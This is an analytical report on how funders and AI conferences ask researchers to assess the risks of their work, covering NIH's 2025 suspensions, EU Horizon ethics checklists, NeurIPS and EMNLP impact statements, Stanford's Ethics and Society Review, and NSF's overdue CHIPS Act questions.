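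Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it with antibiotics. Scientists therefore don't normally expect it to cause a sudden, dangerous epidemic, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. NIH flagged 12 of the tuberculosis projects under the order's entry on making microbes resistant to drugs or harder to detect. This may have happened because people who study drug resistance have to work with resistant microbes. But an experiment was supposed to count as dangerous only if it could also have serious consequences for society.

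The best evidence that some of the suspensions were mistakes comes from NIH reviewers. Treatment Action Group cites *The Washington Post*'s finding that Memoli added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies to the list after agency experts had judged them safe. If the experts were right, at least about a quarter of the suspended projects were false alarms. Treatment Action Group has an interest in tuberculosis funding, but some people who want much stricter rules also thought the list was poor.

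Their main complaint was that NIH had left projects out. Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, reports that the list contained almost no projects on viruses. Ebright told Britschgi that dozens of projects on bird flu and on the SARS and MERS coronaviruses met the definition, and accused the officials in charge of virology grants of deliberately failing to report them. Officials could also have left these projects out because they read the vague definition narrowly.

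If both groups of critics are right, NIH's screening stopped work on tuberculosis but left out the riskiest work on bird flu, which suggests that it was bad at telling dangerous projects from safer ones. A low threshold for suspicion would not explain this alone, because it would have caught more of the dangerous projects too.

In July 2025, the American Society for Microbiology wrote to NIH on behalf of 40 organizations that the suspensions were making the country more vulnerable to infectious disease (ASM, 2025). NIH later paused at least several more projects. According to Huxiu, some of the paused studies looked at antibodies and did not work directly with a pathogen. The projects remain on hold until NIH has rules for applying the 2026 policy, so many of the researchers have probably been waiting for well over a year.

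### The dispute over the 2026 policy

Supporters of the new policy argue that the old system relied too much on the goodwill of the people it was meant to check. Officially, agencies had to refer dangerous proposals, but the agency that wanted to fund the research also decided whether anyone else should look at it. Jay Bhattacharya, NIH's director, argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that agencies would no longer be able to assess their own work.

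Britschgi presents the EcoHealth grant as the main evidence, because NIH let the experiments continue during the funding pause and never sent them to the panel afterwards, so the panel had no chance to stop them. He also writes that the panel let almost everything through without changes, but ASPR's record shows that it asked for changes to two projects and rejected parts of the others.

Bryce Nickels, a geneticist at Rutgers who briefly advised NIH on the new rules in 2025, told Britschgi that officials had argued over how much the public would see and whether agencies could bypass the process on national security grounds. He thought the rules should focus "on protecting the public, not protecting the scientists". Ebright feared that the final policy would restrict only research in China and other countries of concern, which he said would be "a tragic error". The ban also covered research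 in the United States.

Opponents think the policy will stop useful research. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, told *Science*, as quoted by SEJ, that it was intended to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious diseases. She also pointed out that scientists do experiments because they can't always predict the results. The new rules require them to make that prediction in writing, and their university can lose its funding if they are wrong.

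In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal, the American Society for Microbiology's chief strategy officer, said that the government should invest in laboratories and training to make the research safer. That would help prevent accidents but not misuse.

In an interview for Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), infection prevention consultant Brenna Doran asked what specific gap another oversight committee would fill. The EcoHealth case suggests an answer, because nobody outside NIH checked its decision that the grant needed no further review. The new independent body could check such decisions, but mostly for proposals that a researcher or agency has already flagged.

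Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long called for tighter controls, told *Science* that the ways the policy could be applied "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Its thresholds are vague, so officials could use it to stop routine work on tuberculosis or let through most of what Ebright wants banned, depending on how cautious they are. The 2025 suspensions suggest that both could happen in the same agency.

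### What the numbers say about the hit rate

The four referrals do not give a hit rate, because nobody knows how many dangerous proposals NIH received. Suppose all four were dangerous. NIH caught every dangerous proposal if there were no others, but only 10% if another 36 went through ordinary review unflagged, and the published record would look much the same either way.

NIH told GAO that it supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year on the pathogens and toxins covered by the older dual-use policies. Most research on a dangerous microbe does not try to make it more dangerous, so the gap between that figure and the four referrals does not by itself show that screening missed projects. The figure also leaves out work on unlisted viruses, including the bat coronaviruses in the EcoHealth grant.

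The disputed cases show that some research that experts consider dangerous went ahead without department-level review, but they are not a random sample, so they can't show how often this happens. Each became known because the researchers wrote about their work in a scientific paper or a report to their funder. The cases would not include dangerous work that attracted no attention or produced nothing worth publishing.

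The lack of a confirmed disaster does not show that screening works. None of the literature GAO reviewed identified an outbreak that definitely resulted from this kind of research, although one of the eight experts it interviewed was convinced that COVID-19 had. Even very dangerous experiments usually end without an accident, so a screen could miss many of them for years before anyone was harmed.

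The false alarm rate for 2025, meaning the share of harmless projects that NIH suspended, is also unknown. Calculating it would require the number of harmless projects NIH examined, including those it left alone, and agreement about which suspended projects were harmless. The reviewers' objections suggest that roughly one in four suspensions was mistaken, but that is a different measure.

The random audits allowed under the 2026 policy could help estimate the hit rate once the independent review body is operating. On the part of its website for reviews under the new policy, ASPR has so far said only that a federally funded research center will run the body and that details will follow.

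## How well do applicants spot the risks of their own research?

Most reviewers start from what applicants have written, as NIH did when it relied on the applicant's account of the risk in the EcoHealth case. The largest body of evidence on how well applicants judge their own research comes from the European Union, where applicants and independent experts check the same proposal against the same list of ethics issues.

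### The EU's checklist

The University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026) lists the ten categories in the ethics table that Horizon Europe applicants fill in: human embryos and embryonic stem cells; human participants; other human cells and tissues; personal data; animals; non-EU countries; environment, health and safety; artificial intelligence (which has its own set of questions); other ethics issues; and potential misuse of results. For each question they answer "yes", applicants give the page of the proposal that addresses the issue. They then explain which ethical problems the project's aims, methods and likely effects could raise, and how they will comply with the law and ethical principles.

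The European Commission suggests that applicants identify misuse by asking whether anything the project uses or produces could do harm if someone modified or enhanced it, and whether it could serve other, unethical purposes. The group training a protein-design model should probably answer yes to both. It would then have to assess the risk and explain how it would prevent misuse, for example by publishing only part of its results. Work that could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons belongs in a separate table of security issues.

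According to the University of Ljubljana, the experts who screen a proposal consider all of it, so they can add issues that the applicant left out. They can clear the proposal, clear it on conditions, such as approval from a local ethics committee, or send it for a fuller assessment. Proposals involving human embryos or embryonic stem cells always get the fuller assessment, and others may get it because of possible misuse, research on monkeys and apes, or AI that works closely with people.

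### What the experts added

*Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* (Buljan, Pina and colleagues, 2021) compared the applicants' answers with the experts' under the EU's previous research programme. It covered three schemes: fellowships for postdoctoral researchers, networks that train doctoral students, and European Research Council (ERC) grants for ambitious basic research. These schemes fund only about 8% to 15% of proposals. The checklist at the time had a separate entry for dual use and none for AI.

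The study covers 8,482 proposals that reached the main funding list between 2016 and 2019 (from 2017 for the ERC). Experts gave conditional clearance to 4,936 of them, or 58%. The other 3,546 raised no ethics issues or received clearance without conditions. The abstract mistakenly gives 3,546 as the number of conditionally cleared proposals, but the figures for the three schemes add up to 4,936.

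In the conditionally cleared proposals, experts named more than twice as many issues as applicants did:

| Research field | Issues named by applicants | Issues named by experts | Experts' total ÷ applicants' total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 3,719 | 7,652 | 2.1 |
| Social sciences and humanities | 2,916 | 6,055 | 2.1 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 1,367 | 4,576 | 3.3 |
| All fields | 8,002 | 18,283 | 2.3 |

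Applicants named fewer issues than the experts in all three schemes. The median applicant named one issue for a fellowship, one for a training network and two for an ERC grant, while the experts' medians were three, four and four respectively.

Physical sciences and engineering had the widest gap relative to what applicants named. This group includes information science, so it would cover many AI projects. Buljan and colleagues suggest that many applicants in these fields don't realise that testing a prototype or software on people raises ethics issues.

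Applicants were better at spotting familiar issues, such as research on people or animals and the use of personal data. The largest gaps in absolute numbers were for non-EU countries and for environment, health and safety. Buljan and colleagues think researchers may see these categories as legal paperwork rather than "true" ethics.

Applicants and experts both rarely named dual use (here meaning military use) or misuse (such as for terrorism). Applicants were worse at identifying these issues than familiar ones. Both groups found the most dual-use issues in the physical sciences and engineering. The study's statistical models merge dual use and misuse with other rare categories, so they can't show what makes an applicant likely to miss a possible misuse.

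Applicants did not seem to improve much with practice, as the median number of issues they named stayed the same over the study period. Applicants from countries with strong research records did no better than others.

### How much of the gap is real?

The totals don't show whether applicants and experts named the same issues, so 8,002 divided by 18,283, or 44%, can't be read as the applicants' hit rate. If an applicant ticked "animals" and an expert ticked "personal data", each total would rise by one, although the two had agreed on nothing.

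The choice of proposals also exaggerates the gap. Buljan and colleagues left out proposals that experts had cleared without conditions, including those where applicants had identified every issue and dealt with it properly. If applicants and experts had named the same two issues in each of the 3,546 other proposals, the experts' total would be 1.7 times the applicants' instead of 2.3 times. The real effect is unknown, because some of those proposals raised no issues. The study also leaves out fellowship and network proposals that went to the fuller assessment, so it misses some of the most serious cases.

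An issue that an expert ticks isn't necessarily a danger either. Buljan and colleagues treat the experts as the "golden standard", but they did not have the proposals and couldn't check whether the experts were right. Many of the issues the experts added may have been missing documents. An applicant who forgets to mention that blood samples will cross the EU's border has missed an ethics issue on the form, but may not have put anyone at risk. Experts can also miss dangers, especially ones the proposal doesn't mention, and the study counts a danger that nobody noticed as no issue.

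For fellowships and training networks, the experts seem to have considered few of the problems urgent enough to delay a grant. Researchers could meet more than 99% of the requirements in these two schemes after signing the grant agreement, usually by the third month of a fellowship or the twelfth month of a network. For ERC grants, about three-quarters of the requirements were due before signing. Experts required an independent ethics adviser or advisory board for only 6.2% of the conditionally cleared proposals.

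The number of issues an applicant named in a category was the best single predictor of how many the experts would name, although it explained only 19% of the variation. This may be because applicants can roughly tell how sensitive their projects are. It may also be because experts look harder where an applicant has admitted a problem, which would make them more likely to miss an unjustified "no".

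### What AI researchers wrote about their own papers

In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required authors to describe the good and bad effects their work could have on society. They wrote these statements after finishing the research, so the statements couldn't prevent it, but they show how AI researchers answer an open-ended question about harm.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. They averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. In 10% of the papers, the authors effectively opted out, sometimes writing only "Not applicable". The conference allowed this for very theoretical work, and the opt-out rate was 25% for theory papers and 2% for papers on applications. Authors also used more words related to "positive" than to "negative". This is a crude measure, but it matches what other researchers found by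 reading the statements.

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, closely read 300 broader impact statements. Efficiency was the most common type of impact (30%), followed by bias (24%), robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%). Many authors discussed efficiency and robustness as technical achievements, without explaining how they would affect anyone outside the field. Only 6% mentioned effects on jobs. None of the 11 types of impact in the study was about AI systems escaping human control.

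Some authors copied the conference's suggested sentence for work with no foreseeable consequences. Others described the benefits at length and then added a general warning. One group wrote that any method of its kind could have military uses and added, "Our work is no exception." This is true but would not help a reviewer decide whether that paper was more dangerous than another.

Another group argued that its method only improved on existing ones and so was unlikely to make misuse easier. That can be a good argument for a single paper, but if every group in a fast-moving field makes it, AI systems could become much more dangerous without any author reporting a significant risk.

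A few authors went much further. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, had the longest statement, at 4,337 words. The statement discussed misuse, fairness and energy use, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on these questions. This shows that researchers can write about their own system's risks in detail when they have the time and the staff.

### From statements to checklists

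NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist in 2021, partly because authors had asked for more guidance and flexibility. One question on the checklist was whether they had discussed potential negative effects on society. They could put this discussion anywhere in the paper, but it now counted towards the page limit. They got an extra page for this and other new requirements, but could use it for something else.

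NeurIPS (2026) still requires the checklist and says authors should consider whether people could use their technology to harm, injure or kill, including through side effects and misuse. It tells reviewers that a "no" on the checklist is usually not a reason to reject a paper, and that they should reward authors for being open about harm. Reviewers can refer a paper to ethics reviewers, who can comment on it but not reject it. Program chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases.

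The checklist asks whether the paper discusses harm, not whether the work could cause any. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a paper on statistical testing, answers "No" and explains that it briefly mentions benefits but does not address negative effects. The answer is complete and honest, and the paper may well be harmless, but a reader learns nothing about its risks. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) criticises the NeurIPS checklist for encouraging researchers to treat ethics statements as bureaucracy.

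EMNLP 2025, a large conference on language processing, published the checklists for its accepted papers. Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analysed 3,214 of them in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* and report that 53% of authors in the main track dismissed the question "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" Authors who answered "no" were supposed to explain why, but 17.1% left the space blank. Across all the questions, 44.9% of the explanations for a "no" were blank or no longer than ten words.

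A short explanation can be good, as Jinnath and Zhao acknowledge, and some papers on language processing may have no risks worth discussing. But a "yes" wasn't always informative either, because some authors who said they had discussed risks pointed to a section that covered only the technical limitations of their method. Funders' forms can cause the same confusion between the risk that research fails and the risk that it does harm.

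### When someone else points out the problem

Authors who hadn't noticed a problem might be expected to fix it once a reviewer pointed it out. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, using papers submitted to ICLR, another leading AI conference. They followed 446 papers that reviewers had flagged for ethics concerns and that authors revised and made public after rejection or withdrawal.

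In 217 of these papers, the authors made no visible change related to the concern. In another 153, they mainly changed how they wrote about it. They changed the research methods or procedures in only 76 papers (17%), for example by removing information that identified people or adding a safety test. Authors often conceded points while reviewers could still raise their scores, but left those concessions out of later versions.

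The study probably misses some of the strongest effects, because researchers who abandoned a project after a flag would have no new version to compare. Some flags may also have been mistaken, and often only one of a paper's three to five reviewers had raised the concern. Still, the results suggest that lack of awareness isn't the only problem. By the time reviewers see a paper, the authors have usually collected the data and built the system. Nishi and colleagues recommend an earlier ethics review, when authors can still change what they collect and build. A funder is better placed to do this, because it can ask before the work begins and make the answer a condition of the grant.

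### Why applicants miss risks

Few researchers learn to work out how others might misuse their experiments. Buljan and colleagues call for better training, although they found no good evidence that existing efforts to promote responsible research are effective.

Applicants also have a stake in how they answer. In Horizon 2020, they had to write an ethics annex only if they declared an issue, so answering "yes" brought extra work and scrutiny that answering "no" usually avoided. Even an honest applicant who has spent months on a proposal may stop looking for risks after finding one that is easy to manage. Ashurst and colleagues make a similar point about AI researchers, who may have an incentive to focus on minor risks or on those that don't threaten their own interests or their employer's.

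Applicants who aren't sure what reviewers want are often safest repeating an answer that has worked before. In 2020, NeurIPS gave authors little official guidance on impact statements. It told them that it would not reject a paper solely because of its impact statement, but said elsewhere that it could reject papers on ethical grounds. This encouraged boilerplate, because authors had little to gain from a careful answer and some reason to fear that a frank one would count against them.

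### What can be said for self-assessment

Applicants usually know their project better than its reviewers do. They know which parts of a method are new, what the early results looked like and what they plan to do next, even if they leave it out of the proposal. A question that gets applicants to share this knowledge can be useful even when they misjudge the risk.

Self-assessment also takes little effort. Ashurst and colleagues cite a survey in which the vast majority of NeurIPS authors had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one. Nanayakkara and colleagues describe it as a small preliminary survey of 50 researchers, so the true shares could be quite different. A funder could not get an expert review of every proposal for so little effort. But some of the poor answers may be due to authors spending too little time thinking about how a new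 technology could go wrong.

Applicants may learn from writing the answer. Some of the surveyed researchers who supported the NeurIPS requirement said that thinking about the answer was the most valuable part, and 16% of respondents had asked others for help. However, EU applicants did not name more issues in later years. Many of them were probably applying for the first time, so the EU figures can't show whether individual researchers improved with practice.

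These advantages make self-assessment a reasonable way to start a review, as long as someone else also looks at the proposals whose applicants report no risk. Stanford's review of AI grants also starts with a statement from the applicants, which a panel reads before the money is released.

### Proposals written with language models

Applicants can now ask a language model to write their risk answers. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* describes a study, led by Dashun Wang and Yifan Qian, of how such models affect US research funding. Proposals with stronger signs of AI-assisted writing were four percentage points more likely to win NIH funding. The researchers found no significant relationship at NSF. At both agencies, these proposals more closely resembled work the agency had recently funded.

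The study found an association, so it doesn't prove that using AI improved anyone's chances. It measured funding success, publications and how distinctive the ideas were, but not answers about risk or ethics, so it is no evidence that AI makes those answers better or worse.

If language models make applicants' risk answers more alike, as they may do for research ideas, most applicants could submit a fluent paragraph about privacy and bias. Reviewers would then find it harder to tell who had thought about the question. Boilerplate was common before ChatGPT, but a careless answer in 2020 was often short and easy to recognise.

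A language model might also identify a danger that the applicant had never considered. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) provides the closest evidence. In this experiment, a model gave NeurIPS authors feedback on their checklists, including 155 comments on ethical and societal considerations, such as advice to discuss the ethical implications of a technology. This shows that a model can remind authors to address the subject, but not that it can identify the particular danger in their work. No one appears to have published a direct test, which would give experts risk answers written with and without a model's help, for proposals with known hazards, and count how many of the hazards each set mentioned.

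## What happened when an AI grant program required ethics review?

In 2020, Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) began withholding grant money from AI researchers until a faculty panel had considered how their projects might harm society. The panel is part of the Ethics and Society Review (ESR), which Bernstein and colleagues created to cover risks that institutional review boards (IRBs) leave out. They tied the review to grants because nearly all researchers need funding, while most AI research at Stanford doesn't require IRB approval.

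### From statement to payment

Applicants attach a statement of about one page to their proposal. For each risk, Stanford Ethics and Society Review's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement* suggests that applicants describe the risk, state a principle that researchers in their field should follow to reduce it, and commit to something specific in their own project that applies the principle. In one example, the risk is that employers or authoritarian governments could use a sensing algorithm for surveillance. The principle is that the people being sensed should have control, and the commitment is to keep all the data on those people's devices.

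The organizers began requiring commitments after seeing early statements in which applicants named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. Other applicants wrote about the safety of their research participants, which the IRB is responsible for. The organizers now tell applicants on the form to leave that out and consider what happens once the research "leaves the lab".

HAI then does its ordinary merit review and sends only the proposals it wants to fund to the panel. At least two professors read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. In the first year, the professors came from nine departments, including computer science, history, medicine and philosophy. They write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5, but applicants see only the comments. The panel meets to discuss the proposals with the highest concern ratings, and decides which ones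 to clear and which teams have to respond.

One of the panel's chairs communicates by email or in a meeting with each team that has to respond. The panelists' first comments are anonymous, to avoid damaging relations between colleagues. When the exchange is over, the panel sends HAI a recommendation, and HAI can release the money. The panel can delay a grant or advise against it, but HAI makes the final decision, including when the panel and the researchers cannot agree.

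### The first year

In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for seed grants, which are small awards for early-stage work. It asked all six large-grant teams and ten of the seed-grant teams (29%) to respond, and it asked three of the seed-grant teams more than once. It eventually supported all 41 proposals.

In 26 of the 35 seed projects, the panelists raised issues that the applicants had not mentioned. The EU's experts also found much that applicants had left out. But the panel cleared 18 of those 26 projects without asking for a response, so overlooking an issue did not usually delay a grant.

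The panelists also sometimes cleared projects whose answers had not convinced them. One team planned to build models that analyze images and other data collected from a distance, for sustainability research. It acknowledged that authoritarian states might use the models for surveillance, but argued that they already had the resources to build their own. The panelists replied that naming a possible misuse does nothing to prevent it, and that the team was only assuming such states would prefer other data. They suggested further steps and cleared the project without requiring the team to respond.

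The panel was more demanding with a large project on AI tutors. It asked how the system would help teachers rather than replace them, and which students the data would represent. It also pointed out that a system rewarded for keeping students engaged might learn to neglect those most likely to drop out. The panel accepted the team's promises to design for classrooms with a teacher present, test the system with diverse groups and consult experts on educational equity.

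Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the lead researchers of the seed projects and received replies from 23 of the 35 projects. Of the respondents, 58% said the process had influenced the design of their research. That percentage is impossible with 23 respondents, but it matches 15 out of 26, and the survey's other overall percentages also fit a total of 26, so a few projects probably sent more than one reply. All the respondents were willing to go through the process again, but 37% of those whose teams had not had to respond to the reviewers would repeat it only if required. Everyone whose team had had to respond would repeat it voluntarily.

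The interviews are more informative, because "influenced" can mean very little. Of 16 researchers from 15 projects, four named a concrete change, and one of these had changed the main research question. Six were too early in their work to name any changes but expected some. Five reported no change, and one said the panel's concerns were about data the team had already collected.

Sarah Billington, a civil engineer, described her team's experience in Stanford HAI's *A New Approach To Mitigating AI's Negative Impact* (2021). The team was designing buildings that sense and respond to their occupants' well-being. The panel worried that employers could use the sensors to monitor staff, a possibility the team had not thoroughly considered. The team started looking at new ways to anonymize the data and expanded its research into how people want the data used.

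The evaluation had no comparison group, so it cannot show what the researchers would have done without the review. Bernstein and colleagues did not measure the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and a few participants had applied partly because of the ethics process. The survey also left out the six large projects, all of which had to respond to the panel. Everyone surveyed had the panel's support, which probably made them view the review more favorably than rejected applicants would have.

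Nobody measured whether the projects later caused less harm. The interviews took place between December 2020 and February 2021, when many projects had barely started. The results are reasonable evidence that researchers will tolerate a one-page statement and some questions from colleagues, but much weaker evidence that the process makes research safer.

### Which risks people raise

By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024). The ESR team records which risks appear in each proposal and in the panelists' comments. The most common were:

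| Risk | Share of HAI projects |
|---|---|
| Bias | 80% |
| Deliberate misuse | 61% |
| Greater inequity | 60% |
| Loss of privacy | 45% |
| Errors or malfunctions of the AI tool | 34% |
| Leaving affected communities out of design and use | 26% |
| Mistakes by users | 23% |

These figures show how often people raised a risk, not how likely or serious it was. A model that is slightly less accurate for one group of patients and a model that could help a poisoner would each add one project to the count.

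The figure for misuse is still high compared with the EU study, where applicants and experts rarely named it. One reason may be that all the Stanford projects involve AI. Another may be that the form lists dual use, meaning that people co-opt a technology for "nefarious purposes", as a common risk. In the first year, before applicants had this list, 10 of the 35 seed teams mentioned dual use in their statements and panelists raised it for 8 projects. It therefore came up in at most 18 of the 35 projects, or 51%. The share seems to have risen since then, although the categories may also have changed.

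Loss of control over AI is not among the common risks, nor was it one of the 14 categories in the first-year evaluation. The closest category was "tool or user error", which covers malfunctions and people misreading a model's output.

This may be because HAI's seed grants pay for small, short projects, many of them about using AI in fields such as health care and education. Few of these teams could build a system that would be hard to control. The published list also stops at 23%, so a concern raised in 10% of projects would not appear on it.

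The panel's makeup is another possible reason. Its first members were interested in subjects such as race, gender, medical ethics, social networks and robotics, but AI safety is not among the many interests that Bernstein and colleagues list. They acknowledge that researchers and panelists may both notice some issues more readily than others.

The form could reinforce any such blind spot. It lists four common risks: unrepresentative data, failure to involve the people affected, dual use and harm to particular groups. The organizers drew the list from what earlier applicants and panelists had raised. If nobody raised loss of control in the first few years, the list would not remind later applicants to consider it. The entry on dual use doesn't cover loss of control, because it assumes that a person is directing the system. Applicants can still write about risks that aren't on the list.

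The projects are probably the main reason, but the published figures aren't enough to rule out the other two. A better test would be to give the panel a proposal for an agent that automates AI research and see whether anyone asks how its developers would keep it under control. Stanford HAI warned that its list describes the problems in current AI research and "will not be relevant forever".

### The toxicity-prediction project

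One team proposed an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals are toxic. Such a tool could help chemists discard dangerous compounds early, but someone could also use it to look for them.

The form's examples of risks and safeguards helped the researchers recognize that people could misuse the tool to identify and develop toxic chemicals. They promised to tell users what the tool was for and to monitor how people used it. The panel thought these measures weren't enough because the tool would be so attractive to malicious users, and it encouraged the team to develop stronger ones. Telling users what the tool is for won't stop someone who means to cause harm, and monitoring works only while the developers control access to the tool.

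The researchers then consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. HAI does not explain what was missing. Hanke, Rath and colleagues describe a similar problem with AI models trained on biological data in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (2026). They found no binding requirements or standard frameworks for reducing the risk of misuse, and argue that rules written for laboratories do not suit models. They also cite a report on more than 1,100 biological models, fewer than 1.5% of which had any safeguards against misuse. Once developers publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), they can't take them back or see how others use them.

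The team voluntarily went back to the panel for more advice. The request led the ESR to start developing its own framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine. HAI has not reported whether the team released the tool or which safeguards it finally adopted.

This is the clearest example of a question set drawing attention to a dangerous capability in an AI project. It is also a favorable case, because the danger was close to the project's stated purpose, the applicants were willing to write it down, and they kept looking for a way to address it after the panel commented. It does not show how the panel would have dealt with a team that left the danger out or refused to do more.

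### Has the panel stopped a project?

There appears to be no public record of HAI refusing a project because of the ethics review. In the first year it funded every project the panel reviewed, although at least one panelist had wanted to veto several. In 2024 HAI said that when no feasible safeguard is enough, the panel explains to the team why it thinks the benefits do not outweigh the risks, and then informs the funder. This may have happened, but HAI gave no examples or numbers.

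The organizers see refusal as a last resort. Margaret Levi, a political scientist who helped create the process, said in 2021 that "the decisions are ultimately up to the individual researcher". The researchers were fairly open to letting the panel reject especially problematic proposals. None of the survey respondents disagreed more than slightly with the idea, and 11 of the 16 interviewees supported it to some degree, though five of those 11 wanted the panel to try to fix a proposal first.

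Most of the doubters were engineers. One argued that a worrying possible outcome can make a technology more important to study, because others will develop it anyway. A medical researcher asked how much authority the panel should have if it faces no consequences when a project it approved proves harmful.

Bernstein and colleagues argue that the process does not threaten academic freedom, because researchers can look for money elsewhere. But this also limits the harm a refusal could prevent, since another funder may have no ethics review.

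It is also unclear who checks that teams keep their ethics commitments. In 2021 the organizers were arranging for teams to report each year on changes relevant to their ethics statements. The call for Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* requires a final report on findings, impact, future plans and publications, but does not mention the ethics commitments.

### The process in 2026

HAI still uses the review. It expected to award about 25 seed grants of up to $75,000 each in 2026 and required every applicant to include a one-page ethics statement. The panel's recommendations are one of seven selection criteria.

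The first stage of Stanford HAI's larger grants looks more like DARPA's process. For the *2026 Hoffman-Yee Grant*, HAI chose which teams could submit a full proposal based on a two-page letter. In the letter, teams answered several questions taken almost word for word from Heilmeier's, including "Who cares?" His question about risk had become "What are the risks and payoffs?", which applicants could easily read as a question about whether the project might fail.

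The organizers hoped that other universities would copy the process, and planned to share their forms and instructions. In 2021 James Landay, then HAI's associate director, predicted that some version of it would become the norm in AI development. No other university appears to have announced adopting the process. One obstacle may be the faculty time it takes. Bernstein and colleagues thought that reviewing several hundred proposals instead of 40 would require staff or junior researchers to sort them first, which might halve the number that professors had to read.

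### The National Science Foundation's missing questions

The US government could have taken the idea much further. Section 10343 of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, codified in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, required the National Science Foundation (NSF) to change its proposal instructions by August 9, 2024. Applicants would have to address ethical and societal considerations "where such considerations are applicable", and NSF would have to evaluate what they wrote.

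The law suggests that applicants describe any readily foreseeable risks to society, including those from technologies their research could make possible, and how they would reduce those risks. They could instead state that no such risks are apparent. This option would let a theorist avoid inventing a danger, but it would also let careless applicants avoid looking for risks. NSF's director would decide how much the answers count.

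The National Science Foundation (NSF) missed the deadline. On August 27, 2024, it published its *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343* (2024) to ask the public how to carry out the law. Comments were first due on November 15, but NSF later extended this to December 13. It asked seven questions, including which research might cause significant harm and what problems could arise from changing merit review. It promised only to use the answers "at its discretion".

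The Stanford group suggested that NSF expand its "broader impacts" statement to cover harm to society as well as benefits, rather than copy the group's whole process. Reviewers would then consider how the project could hurt society and whether the team had a way to detect harm and was qualified to deal with it. The group thought adding one or two people to an existing review panel might take less time than setting up a separate one.

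This would correct an old weakness in NSF's review. In *Making the Most of the "Ethical and Societal Considerations"* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2023), David Guston cites the philosopher Adam Briggle's criticism that NSF treats all broader impacts as positive, although innovation produces losers as well as winners.

However, the foundation's governing board has since called the two existing merit review criteria "appropriate and sufficient" and proposed renaming "Broader Impacts" as "Societal Benefits" (National Science Board, 2025). The board made six recommendations but did not suggest that applicants discuss harm. Only 53% of the NSF staff it surveyed thought it was clear how to assess broader impacts, compared with 96% for intellectual merit, so a question about harm would probably need detailed guidance.

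The National Science Foundation does not appear to have issued the instructions on ethical and societal considerations, though it has changed its rules to carry out another section of the same act. In a supplement to its proposal guide, it barred funding for universities that have agreements with Confucius Institutes, Chinese-backed language and culture centers, unless the universities get a waiver.

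NSF's planned replacement for the guide may not include them either. *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026) summarizes the main changes in the draft, including stricter research security and wider powers to end grants, and mentions no new question about harm to society. The summary covers only selected changes, however, and NSF has not finished revising the draft. The requirement was still in the U.S. Code in March 2026, and NSF is now more than two years late in meeting it.

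## Which question sets ask about dangerous AI capabilities?

Funders that ask about AI mostly want to know whether a system is fair, who might misuse it and which foreign organisations might obtain it. These questions don't cover whether the research would make AI systems more capable in dangerous ways. For example, an AI agent could treat every user fairly and come from a team with no foreign partners, but still be very hard to control.

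### The EU's AI questions

Horizon Europe applicants who say that their project involves AI must explain whether this "could raise ethical concerns related to human rights and values", according to the European Society of Endocrinology's *Artificial Intelligence in Horizon Europe proposals*. The European Commission's guide, which dates from 2021 and was still current in March 2026, divides this into four questions. Could the system:

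1. stigmatise people or discriminate against them?
2. "interact, replace or influence human decision-making processes"?
3. harm society or the environment?
4. raise any other ethical issue, for example because it is deceptive, encourages addiction or looks like a living person?

Applicants who answer yes to the second question have to explain how people will keep meaningful control over the most important parts of the decision. Those who answer yes to the third have to justify the need for this particular technology and plan for its risks, including those after release. In serious or complex cases, they also need an assessment of the system's effects on human rights or of the algorithm's wider impact.

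Karatzas (2022), in a presentation on the programme's ethics rules, explains that scientific reviewers judge whether the AI system in a proposal is technically robust, which includes its accuracy, reliability and resistance to attack. Ethics experts take that judgment into account and can then attach conditions to the grant. Robustness is a poor measure of danger, because a model that designed toxins accurately and reliably would do well on this test.

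The question about human decisions comes closest to asking about loss of control. A group building an agent that automates AI research would hand many decisions to software, such as which experiment to run next. But the Commission's examples are decisions about people's lives, health and rights, or about economic, social and political matters, so the group could reasonably answer no. If it answered yes, it would have to say who supervises the agent, but not what the agent might be able to do after several rounds of improvement or if someone used it without that supervision.

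Applicants who can't yet identify the risks of their AI system may instead describe how they will detect and deal with problems later, or explain why they don't need to. This suits AI research better than making applicants guess, because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. But applicants can easily postpone the question unless somebody checks during the project that they are following their procedure.

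### NSF's research security review

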